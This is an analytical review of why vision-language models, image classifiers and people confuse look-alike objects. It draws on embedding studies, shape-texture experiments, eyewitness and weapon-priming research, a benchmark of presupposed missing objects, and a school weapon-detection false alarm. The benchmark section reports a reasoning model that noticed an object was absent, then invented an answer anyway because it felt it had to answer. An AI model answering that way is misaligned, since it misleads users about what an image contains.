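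To test this, they collected pictures for 746 concepts and checked more than 15,000 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". They computed *B* − *A* + *C* from the embeddings and checked whether *D* was among the ten concepts nearest the result. Every text model found *D* more than 75% of the time, while every picture model found it less than 45% of the time. Because the relations differ, no linear map can match all the concepts exactly. Part of the gap comes from words like the names of countries, which a handful of photographs represents poorly. An adapter can also work well on most pictures without matching every concept exactly.

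In a second experiment, the researchers trained versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, after removing every captioned example of certain objects. The picture model had already learned to classify these objects, and the language model already had the words for them. A version with 7 billion parameters named these objects in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. Some of its mistakes resemble those people make with look-alikes. Without a link from the picture to the right word, the model produced the word for something similar, describing a woman with an umbrella as holding "a colorful kite" and a pizza as a round pie.

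The same may be true of RoLA. People who caption a photograph of an alligator probably seldom call it real, so CLIP had few chances to link that word to how real alligators look. Gideoni and colleagues did not test this, but they trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different picture models. The versions whose picture and language embeddings agreed more tended to do better on four tests of simple visual failures. This correlation almost disappeared on two tests that depend more on reasoning, which makes it less likely that some picture models were simply better at everything. But the researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that making the embeddings agree more reduces the failures.

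### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

A better sentence or adapter doesn't help if the picture's embedding has lost the relevant detail. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of pictures that look different but that CLIP embeds almost identically, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. To check that the pictures differed, it kept only pairs with a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without any text. It called these "CLIP-blind pairs".

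Researchers wrote simple questions about 150 pairs of similar pictures, asking about a detail that differed, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model earned a point only if it was right about both pictures in a pair, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the vision-language models tested, which dated from late 2023, scored below 25%, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it.

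Unlike a toy gun and a real one, which also look alike to people, these pairs look alike only to CLIP. This is probably because CLIP was trained to match pictures to captions. Few captions mention which way a dog is facing, so CLIP could match them without recording that detail. Larger versions of CLIP did not solve the problem. In a test with 135 pairs, where a model had to match each picture to the right description, the original CLIP scored 19% and the best of its successors scored 39%. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two of nine kinds of detail, one related to colour and the other to an object's state.

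Two vision-language models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This would fit with the image encoder being the bottleneck, but a correlation across nine kinds of detail is weak evidence. Later work tried to repair the encoder. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brought CLIP's embeddings closer to DINOv2's and gained only two to three percentage points on the matching test. *un²CLIP* (2025) also reports an improvement, using a different retraining method.

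Newer vision-language models do much better on the original questions. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on them. On average, the models got both pictures right in 64% of pairs, with scores ranging from 40% for xAI's Grok 4 to 84% for Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The Llama model answered 91.9% of individual questions correctly, not far below people. It is older than Grok 4, so a later release date doesn't guarantee a higher score. However, the questions have been public since 2024, and some models may have been trained on them.

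The most recent models still fail at many visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The best of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of them correctly at least once in three attempts. It did far better at fine-grained discrimination (83.4%) than at counting (27.5%). The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so Astra would go wrong less often with everyday pictures than these figures suggest. The questions also don't ask whether an object is real or a copy.

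### Shape and texture

A toy alligator usually has roughly the right outline but the wrong surface, so a model's answer may depend on which one it relies on. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews the best-known experiments on this, including one that Geirhos led. His team used software to combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People almost always named the shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, named the texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the network's design.

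Other results also suggested that image-recognition networks rely less on shape than people do. A network called BagNet, which examines small patches of a picture and can't use an object's overall shape, performed about as well as several standard networks. When Geirhos and others retested 52 networks in 2021, some newer ones, including CLIP, relied on shape more than older ones did but still less than people did.

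Critics have since questioned what the mixed pictures measure. Researchers usually summarise the results in a score, which *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives as

$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the *N*s count the pictures that the network classified by shape and by texture. The score leaves out pictures for which the network named neither. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score, 0.8, as one that manages 80% and 20%. The problem is a practical one. When they let standard networks choose from all their usual categories instead of a short list, the networks named the shape in 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21%, so most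 answers were neither. People had trouble too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement about the textures was only 0.29.

In the mixed pictures, the texture often covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background made ordinary networks rely more on shape, by about as much as special training did. The human volunteers in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

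Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also raised the points about backgrounds and icons. They tested networks by weakening shape or texture one at a time, instead of setting one against the other, and measuring how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid broke up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid broke up smaller parts as well. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures.

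The standard network ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without the texture and 83% with the coarse shuffle. With the fine shuffle it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The small pieces still contained their texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept more of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks rely on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which may have reduced the networks' accuracy more than people's. The same network with a more modern training method kept 62% with the fine shuffle. Of all the models in the study, those trained on pictures with text came closest to people.

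This partly reconciles the two sides. BagNet's patches could contain local shapes as well as textures, and an older network could use either to classify an image from small regions without checking how they fit together. An object with the right details in the wrong arrangement would easily mislead such a network.

Reliance on texture explains the mistakes in RoLA less well. A bronze alligator and a pencil drawing of one both have the wrong texture, so if CLIP had relied mainly on texture, it should have easily told them from real alligators. For toys and statues, the surface is often the best clue that the object isn't real, and a model that attends only to shape would miss it. Making models more sensitive to shape, as many researchers have tried to do, could therefore make such mistakes more common.

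### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared errors and eye movements on the same pictures. They showed 45 people photographs from 12 categories, such as dogs, snakes, trains and beds, and tracked where each person looked. When people had to name the category, the photograph stayed up for 150 milliseconds and visual noise followed. The researchers gave all 420 photographs to three networks.

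People were right 90% of the time. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 95%, and two networks trained only on about 15,000 pictures of the 12 categories reached 70% and 76%. The photographs the best network got wrong were not the ones people found hard. The picture-by-picture correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.07. For the other two networks, the correlation with people was 0.03 and 0.13, although these two had a correlation of 0.55 with each other.

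The networks also relied on different parts of the pictures than people did. The researchers divided each photograph into 16 blocks and compared the block where people first looked with the block that contributed most to the network's answer. The two would match by chance about 6% of the time. The network whose design imitates the human visual system matched people in 17% of photographs, and a standard network with the same training did so in 12%. People tend to look at the centre of a picture, and the first network also favoured it, so some of this agreement may have little to do with recognising objects.

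Larger comparisons also found that networks and people make different mistakes. In the 2021 retest of 52 networks, Wichmann and Geirhos report, agreement between even the best network and people about which pictures were hard was only about half as high as agreement among people. Kheradpisheh and colleagues had found something similar in their study of ships and aeroplanes. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which software for detecting human faces responded very differently from people to face-like patterns in objects. Training the software on a small number of animal faces closed about half the gap.

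It is harder to say whether resemblance or shared meaning causes the mistakes. Participants in van Dyck and colleagues' study mostly confused dogs with cats and fish with snakes. The researchers suggest this happened because the categories are "conceptually similar", and add that the surroundings may be similar too. But dogs and cats also look alike, and a fish and a snake can both have scales and a long body. The researchers did not measure how alike the categories look, so their results fit either explanation.

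The cow mug separates resemblance from meaning, and the networks that Bracci and colleagues tested classified it by meaning. Errors with simple shapes give some evidence for resemblance. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) examined cases where CLIP searched a set of artificial pictures for a given shape and returned the wrong one, with the colour held constant. The errors were concentrated in a few pairs that look alike. CLIP confused pentagons and hexagons most often, and it also often confused stars and triangles. All of these words name flat shapes, so that shared meaning can't explain why CLIP confused some pairs far more than others. But CLIP also learned from text, and "pentagon" and "hexagon" tend to appear in similar sentences, which might explain some of the confusion between them.

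## How do wording and expectation turn a resemblance into an error?

A hint or expectation can increase an answer's weight in the choice rule. In an invented example, suppose someone glimpses a folded newspaper, and "newspaper", "magazine" and "television" lie at distances 0, 1 and 4 from it. With equal weights, the viewer answers "magazine" 27% of the time and "television" 1%. If a remark beforehand multiplies the weight of "magazine" by five, its share rises to 64%. A remark that does the same for "television" raises its share only to 6%.

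A misleading hint should cause the most errors when it names something that resembles an object in view. The classic experiments on people varied the hint but did little to test the effect of resemblance. *PVFH-Bench*, a recent test of vision-language models, varies both.

### The barn that wasn't in the film

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, studied questions that take an object's existence for granted. In four experiments, she showed short films to 490 people and asked them about what they had seen. In the first experiment, 150 students watched a film of a car running a stop sign and causing a collision. Loftus then asked half of them how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign", and the other half how fast it was going "when it turned right". A few minutes later, 53% of the first group said they had seen a stop sign, compared with 35% of the second.

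The film did contain a stop sign, so the question may only have refreshed people's memory of it. In another experiment, 150 students watched a film of a car accident that showed no barn. Half were then asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", and the other half were asked the same question without the barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

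A false number had a similar effect. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question that mentioned either four or twelve demonstrators. A week later, students who had been asked about four recalled an average of 6.40, and those who had been asked about twelve recalled 8.85. The difference remained when Loftus excluded the few students who had simply repeated the number from the question.

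Perhaps people said they had seen the barn only because they remembered the word. To test this, Loftus showed 150 students a film in which a car hits a baby carriage. One group then answered direct questions about five things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that presupposed those things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A third group answered neither kind. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions.

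| Not in the film | "Yes" with no earlier question | "Yes" after a direct question | "Yes" after a presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Mentioning the objects may have had some effect, but the difference between the first two columns was not statistically reliable. Wording that presupposed the objects were present clearly had a larger effect.

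The woman pushing the baby carriage is the only item on the list with an obvious counterpart in the film, where a man pushed the carriage. It drew the most false reports in every group. It also had the largest increase over the group with no earlier question, 28 percentage points compared with 16 to 22 for the other items. We would expect this from the choice rule, but it is a single item, and students in 1975 may have expected a woman to be pushing a baby carriage whatever they saw.

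Loftus concluded that people add the presupposed object to their memory of the event and later rebuild the scene with the object in it. A simpler explanation also fits her results: a student who hadn't noticed what stood beside the road might trust the questioner and answer "yes" without picturing a barn. The experiments measured only what people reported, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Even after the presupposing questions, 71% of the answers were "no", and nobody could watch the film again to check.

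### A face before a gun or a tool

Expectations can also come from the scene. In Payne's *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), 31 non-Black undergraduates saw a photograph of a Black or White man's face for 200 milliseconds, then a handgun or a hand tool for another 200 milliseconds before a black-and-white pattern covered it. The students had to ignore the face and press one key for a gun and another for a tool. The tools were two kinds of pliers, a socket wrench and an electric drill. Some, such as the drill, look more like guns than others.

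With unlimited time, the students made mistakes on only about 6% of trials. The face did not reliably affect how many mistakes they made, but it did affect their speed. They recognised guns in 423 milliseconds on average after a Black face and 441 after a White one, while tools took 454 and 446. In a second experiment, 32 students had to answer within about half a second. They called a tool a gun 37% of the time after a Black face and 31% after a White one, compared with 8% and 6% without the deadline. The deadline affected these errors much more than the face did.

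The effect can also run in the other direction. *Best laid plans* (Payne, Lambert and Jacoby, 2002) found that White faces led people to mistake weapons for harmless objects.

Do people who make this mistake actually see a gun? Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005), in *Mental control and visual illusions*, first separated two quantities. *D* is the probability that a person tells a gun from a tool and answers accordingly. *A* is the probability of answering "gun" when that fails. Then

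$$P(\text{“gun”}\mid\text{gun})=D+(1-D)A,\qquad P(\text{“gun”}\mid\text{tool})=(1-D)A$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives *D*, and dividing the second by 1 − *D* gives *A*. In their experiment, 33 students called 94% of guns and 11% of tools "gun" after a Black face, so *D* is 0.94 − 0.11 = 0.83 and *A* is 0.11 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.65. After a White face, the figures were 92% and 9%, so *D* is again 0.83 but *A* is about 0.53. (The researchers calculated *A* for each student separately and got slightly lower averages, 0.63 and 0.48.) The face changed how often students answered "gun" when they couldn't distinguish the objects, but not how well they distinguished them. In the choice rule, this means the weights changed but the distances did not.

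The students also rated their confidence after each hurried answer, with no time limit, though the object had already disappeared from the screen. These ratings alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. In a second experiment, 33 new students were asked "Actually gun or tool?" after each hurried answer. Their unhurried second answers were almost perfect and showed no effect of the face. Payne and colleagues infer that people usually saw the tool correctly but pressed the wrong key before they could stop themselves.

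That conclusion may not extend to poor viewing conditions. The students repeatedly saw clear photographs of only eight objects. Someone looking at a dark or blurred object has less information to correct a first answer, so an expectation might determine what they believe as well as which key they press. Police officers who respond to a camera's gun alert, as at Kenwood High School near Baltimore in 2025, also have a possible answer in mind before they see the object.

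### Has the effect held up?

Many findings about priming, in which one picture or word affects the response to the next, did not recur when other researchers repeated the experiments. The priming effect in the weapon task has been reproduced more reliably. *The Weapons Identification Task* (Rivers, 2017) combined 33 tests of the effect on errors and found an average effect size of 0.45, where 0 means no effect. The average for reaction times, from 15 tests, was 0.33. Two checks found no publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, though such checks can miss it.

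Rivers also found the effect when repeating the experiment with 82 students and new pictures, including photographs of 48 men and of five guns and five tools, each in four orientations. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Rosen reproduced the difference in reaction times with a national online sample.

Researchers disagree more about what the task measures. In a University of Mannheim dissertation, Laukenmann found that the bias comes mainly from a stronger tendency to answer "gun" after a Black face, which fits the earlier analysis. But when participants deliberately used race as a clue, the face also affected how well they told the objects apart. So an expectation may have an additional effect when people act on it knowingly.

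Results from the weapon task also agree only partly with results from other tasks meant to measure the same thing. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) gave 372 people the weapon task, a simulation in which they decided whether to shoot, and a test of associations between words and pictures. The researchers made the procedures as similar as possible, but a person's racial bias on one task correlated only moderately with their bias on another. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, a large study that used a shooting task, participants were no more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed White men, though they shot armed Black men more often than armed White men. They had answered questions about prejudice beforehand, which may have made them more careful.

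It is therefore fairly certain that a face can shift hurried answers in this task, but much less certain how often this happens outside it. Ohio State University's *Whites More Likely To Misidentify Tools As Guns* (2004), which announced the experiments with second answers, describes the task as much less complex than real encounters.

### The newspaper and the magazine

One photograph in *PVFH-Bench* shows a person on a bench holding a folded newspaper. There is no magazine in the picture. When Qwen3.5-Plus, a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to say whether the magazine was mainly in the upper or lower half, it answered the lower half.

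The collection has 258 photographs from COCO. For each one, Qwen3.5-Plus chose a clearly visible object and a look-alike, something absent from the picture that a person might mistake the object for at a glance. The object had to belong clearly to one category and not the other, so "bottle" could not be the look-alike for a wine bottle. A model also named an ordinary object that was missing from the picture and did not have to resemble anything in it.

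Each photograph then came with four questions. Two were directly about whether something was there, and two were about the position or size of something missing, as Loftus had asked about the barn. For the second pair, a model had to reject the assumption that the object was there, for example by saying that there was no magazine, or decline to choose. The examples below use a television as the ordinary missing object.

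| Kind of question | Example | Right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the real object is there | Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Asks whether the look-alike is there | Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| Presupposes an ordinary missing object | Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There isn't one | 72.8% |
| Presupposes the look-alike | Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There isn't one | 43.5% |

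The models nearly always recognised the real object, so the pictures weren't difficult. The models gave the wrong answer in about 22% of cases with resemblance alone, about 27% with a presupposition alone, and more than half with both.

The ten models differed greatly. Qwen3.5-Plus rejected the presupposed look-alike 74.8% of the time. The smallest version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, did so for five of the 258 pictures (1.9%). It also rejected ordinary missing objects only 19.4% of the time. The choice rule doesn't explain that figure, since under the rule a model should rarely accept a missing television that looks like nothing in the picture. The model seems to have accepted almost any object that a question presupposed.

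POPE, an older benchmark, would have missed much of the problem because it tests only whether models can tell if an object is present. Two of the ten models, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored about 89% on POPE, but when a question presupposed a look-alike, each rejected it only 58% of the time.

### What the 29 points measure

The third and fourth kinds of question use the same sentence patterns and photographs and differ only in the missing object. The fall from 72.8% to 43.5%, about 29 percentage points, therefore measures the effect of choosing a look-alike as the missing object, beyond that of the false presupposition alone.

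The averages, however, count five of the models twice, once in their ordinary mode and once with step-by-step reasoning. For the ten models in their ordinary mode alone, accuracy falls from 71.9% to 45.2%, a loss of about 27 points. If the two sources of error acted independently, a model's accuracy with both present would be roughly the product of its accuracies with each one alone. For these ten models, those products average about 56%, but the actual average was 45%. Most of the models did worse than they would have if the errors were independent, which we would expect if a hint is more persuasive when something in the picture resembles what it names. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model, showed no such extra loss.

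Some of the 27 points may come from similarity in meaning rather than appearance. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-Plus sample pairs such as lemon and lime or crow and raven, which are close in both, as are a magazine and a newspaper. Some pairs in RoLA, the collection of real objects and look-alikes, have a similar problem, though a toy alligator and a real one are very different things. To isolate appearance, the researchers would need pairs like the banana and the canoe, plus missing objects that are close in meaning to the real one but look different.

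Context may matter as well, because a magazine would be expected on a park bench, while an ordinary missing object might not be. The ordinary objects were also much less varied, with 36 kinds compared with 160 kinds of look-alike. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) introduces HalluScope, a test designed to address context. It has separate questions about missing objects that are unrelated to the scene and missing objects that would fit it. Further questions presuppose that the fitting objects are present, for instance by asking what colour they are. HalluScope doesn't select these objects for resemblance, so combining the two designs could show how much of the loss comes from resemblance and how much from context.

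### Why did reasoning make the models less accurate?

Five of the ten models can write out intermediate steps before answering. Doing so made little difference to their accuracy on direct questions but lowered it when the question assumed the presence of an object that was not in the image.

| Kind of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the real object is there | 98.0% | 97.7% |
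| Asks whether the look-alike is there | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Presupposes an ordinary missing object | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Presupposes the look-alike | 60.9% | 40.2% |

All five models got worse at rejecting the presupposed look-alike with reasoning. Qwen3.5-Plus dropped from 74.8% to 36.8%. The comparison is less direct for the two Qwen3-VL models, because their reasoning versions are separate models with different training, but the other three models also got worse. When the researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two of those three, more reasoning did not steadily improve performance.

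For the photograph of the bench, Qwen3.5-Plus's written steps suggest that it treated an uncertain match as evidence for the object in the question, and that each later step built on that match. It began by looking for the magazine and described what it found as "a newspaper or a large magazine". It then located the object and called it "the magazine (or newspaper)", and its final answer mentioned only the magazine. It never treated the existence of a magazine as something to check.

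In another case, the model was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, and it did notice in its reasoning that there was no licence plate. It then wrote, "But I have to answer the question", considered which nearby sign the user might have meant, and picked "right".

In more than two thirds of the errors that reasoning models made when a question presupposed a look-alike, the same model had correctly said, when asked directly, that the look-alike was absent from the picture. A language model sorted these errors by cause, and the cause it assigned most often was that the reasoning had used the real object as evidence for the missing one. In a comparison of 50 pairs of questions, when the question presupposed the look-alike, the models gave the part of the picture showing the real object 17% more weight per word or word fragment while producing an answer. This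 fits the explanation, but it is weak support because the values varied widely from case to case.

Extra time helped Payne's students and hurt these models, but the comparison is unfair because only the students' question, "Actually gun or tool?", included the right answer as an option. A model asked "Upper half or lower half?" can reason at length without considering whether there is a magazine. The models' good results on direct questions suggest that asking first whether the object is there would prevent many of the errors. *PVFH-Bench* recommends research on such checks but doesn't test any.

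### How far can these results be trusted?

Because models built most of the test and marked the answers, the researchers checked a sample of 200 questions by hand. They confirmed 41 of 43 real objects and 113 of 114 missing ones. They agreed with the judge, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-Flash, on 95.5% of answers overall and 92% of answers about presupposed look-alikes. When a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, re-marked the ten models' ordinary answers, the loss due to the look-alike was 28 points instead of 27.

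The judges disagreed most about Seed-2.0-Lite, a model from ByteDance. The first judge scored its accuracy with presupposed look-alikes at 68.6% and the second at 54.3%. The model often answered that the object was missing and then gave the position of the look-alike. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the question is for. A person asked "Is the magazine in the upper half or the lower half?" might also say "lower half", knowing that it is a newspaper and assuming that the questioner had used the wrong word. The researchers didn't test people on these questions, so we don't know how often people would answer this way. Such an answer matters more if it goes into a record stating that the picture contains a magazine.

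Qwen3.5-Plus's lead is also somewhat suspect, because the same model chose the pairs and may have picked objects it recognises especially well. The second judge rules out favouritism in the marking but can't correct for the choice of pairs.

The test included no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GPT-5.4-mini served only as a judge, and the Google models tested were open. The averages therefore don't show how often the most capable current systems make the same mistake. Those systems do sometimes accept a false presupposition about what they can see. *Learning to Look* (2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which even frontier models described images they had not been given.

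## Why do weapon-detection cameras react to harmless objects and gestures?

Weapon-detection software searches live video from a building's existing security cameras for visible guns. Schools, hospitals and transit systems use it, and a false detection can bring armed police.

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how Omnilert, a company that sells weapon-detection systems, issues an alert. The software picks out an object that resembles a gun and rates how likely it is to be a threat. If the rating reaches a cut-off, an Omnilert employee checks the picture before passing it to the school's security staff, who may also get a video clip and an enlarged view of the object. School officials then decide whether to call the police.

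### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. A camera near the group set off an alert from Omnilert's weapon-detection software, which the county had installed in all its schools by spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

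| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police official who works with them review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's assigned police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

According to the students' lawsuit, officers with drawn guns ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun.

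Staff had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation didn't stop them, and The Baltimore Banner reported its findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it in a text message on a phone, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general thought that anyone doing this could miss the separate cancellation message.

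In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, one of the students' lawyers accuses the principal of overriding the cancellation. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint alleges that she took a screenshot from the original alert and sent it to the school's officer, who forwarded it. A screenshot doesn't include the video or any later cancellation. The officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which presented the weapon as a fact even though the picture was doubtful. Another of the students' lawyers told Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that all the officers had photographs of the boy with the bag. The lawsuit claims that they didn't look at the picture before drawing their guns.

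The students sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, lists the defendants as the company, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Omnilert said it was sorry for the fear the students experienced and would respond to the complaint in court. No court has ruled on the allegations.

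The district had already retrained its administrators in November 2025. East County Times' *BCPS Wants Public Feedback on Omnilert System* reports that the district asked families and staff that same month for their views on continuing to pay for weapon detection. Its contract with Omnilert runs until 2027.

### A bag, the light or a hand?

The inspector general concluded that the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", had triggered the alert, not the bag of chips itself. He was holding something that stuck out a little beyond his fingers, slightly tilted and near his hip or pocket. Most press reports, like the lawsuit, say that the software mistook the bag for a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, had given a fuller explanation within two days, blaming the unusual lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it (Griffin, 2025).

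These accounts overlap more than they seem to. Mitchell also mentioned the grip, and the object the inspector general described was presumably the bag. BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon* quotes Allen as saying "it was two hands and one finger out". An outstretched finger or the edge of a crumpled bag might look like the end of a gun barrel in a small, badly lit picture.

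Accounts differ on whether the picture would fool most people. Mitchell said it still looked like a gun to most people, even now that everyone knew it wasn't one. The police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy. According to the lawsuit, all three officials who cancelled the alert recognised the bag within two minutes, though the video may have helped them.

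A description of the picture isn't enough to tell which part of it set off the software. To find out, someone would have to run the software on altered versions of the scene, such as the same hand without the bag, the bag lying on a bench, or the same grip in better light. Burgert and colleagues used a similar method to test how networks use shape and texture.

Still, the inspector general's account is plausible, because "a person holding a gun" describes an action as well as an object. A distant pistol takes up little of the picture, and the hand hides part of it. The hand and arm together are larger and easier to see. People photographed with guns usually hold them with a particular grip, so a model trained on such photographs could treat the grip as a sign of a gun. Deer and trees appear together in the same way in the photographs that Brust and Denzler compared. A model that relied on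 the grip would also mistake holding a phone, a tool or a snack in the same position for holding a gun, even if the object looked little like one.

Different actions can also look the same in a single frame. Someone lowering a bag towards a pocket may pass through the same position as someone drawing a pistol from a pocket, and the frame doesn't show what the person did before or after, such as eating from the bag. It also flattens depth, so a thin, soft bag seen edge-on can have the outline of a solid object.

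It is not clear how much the software used beyond single frames. The inspector general spoke of movement, but a single frame can show the position and angle of a hand. The Baltimore Banner says the software searches image frames for people and the objects around them, whereas Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that systems of this type also analyse movements. Video does not always settle the matter for a human viewer either. According to the inspector general, the principal also watched the video, and it apparently did not reassure her.

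### The clarinet in Florida

Both the object and the gesture may have contributed to another false alarm. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo locked down after software from ZeroEyes, an Omnilert competitor, identified a student's clarinet as a gun. A clarinet looks more like a gun than a bag of Doritos does, because it is long, dark and tubular, like a rifle barrel. The principal also asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student had been holding the clarinet like a weapon.

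ZeroEyes trains its software on pictures of more than 100 types of firearm. Its analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police, so at both schools at least one analyst apparently misread the picture too.

### Did race play a part?

All four students at Kenwood are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that race influenced the alert. The inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the software is designed to ignore race and gender and respond only to a moving object. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Ruling that out would require comparing false alerts across groups of students.

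After the software raised the alert, people decided how to respond, and race may have influenced their decisions. In the weapon-identification task, seeing a Black face made hurried viewers more likely to call a tool a gun. The grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white.

### What "fewer than 1%" measures

Staff in Baltimore County have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as a finding that 99% of the alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawsuit describes the finding in much the same way. That may be close to the truth,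 but an alert that didn't require a call to the police wasn't necessarily a false positive.

An alert can be right about the object and still need no police, since the software might spot the pistol on a police officer's belt. It is less clear whether an alert about a toy gun counts as a false positive. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert too, and its head of school security, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin that the district had had no false positives. Yet he described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he apparently doesn't count alerts about toys as false positives. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* reports what seems to be a weaker version of the same claim, that the district had had no false positives as severe as the one at Kenwood.

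In November 2025, an AI security system also reported a possible gun at Parkville High School, in the same county as Kenwood. Police found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

More importantly, the two percentages have different denominators. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless things it flags, while the inspector general's figure is a share of alerts. Calculating the false-positive rate would require knowing how many harmless objects the software checked and correctly ignored. Omnilert's employees had also reviewed the alerts before the schools received them, so the figure doesn't measure how often the software goes wrong on its own.

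The false-positive rate per frame can be tiny even when nearly all the alerts are false. One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Over 180 school days, that would be 2,160 a year, which fits the "thousands" of alerts since 2023. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If each supplied one frame per second around the clock (a rate assumed for illustration), the software would check about 820 million frames a day. Twelve false alerts would then be one in every 68 million frames.

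### Why most alerts are false when guns are rare

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system checks 1,000,000 objects, of which 10 are guns. It detects 95% of the guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless objects. On average it will find 9.5 guns and raise about 1,000 false alerts, so only 0.9% of its alerts are true. In general, if *b* is the base rate of guns, *d* the share of guns that the system detects and *f* its false-positive rate, then

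$$P(\text{gun}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| System detects every gun | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
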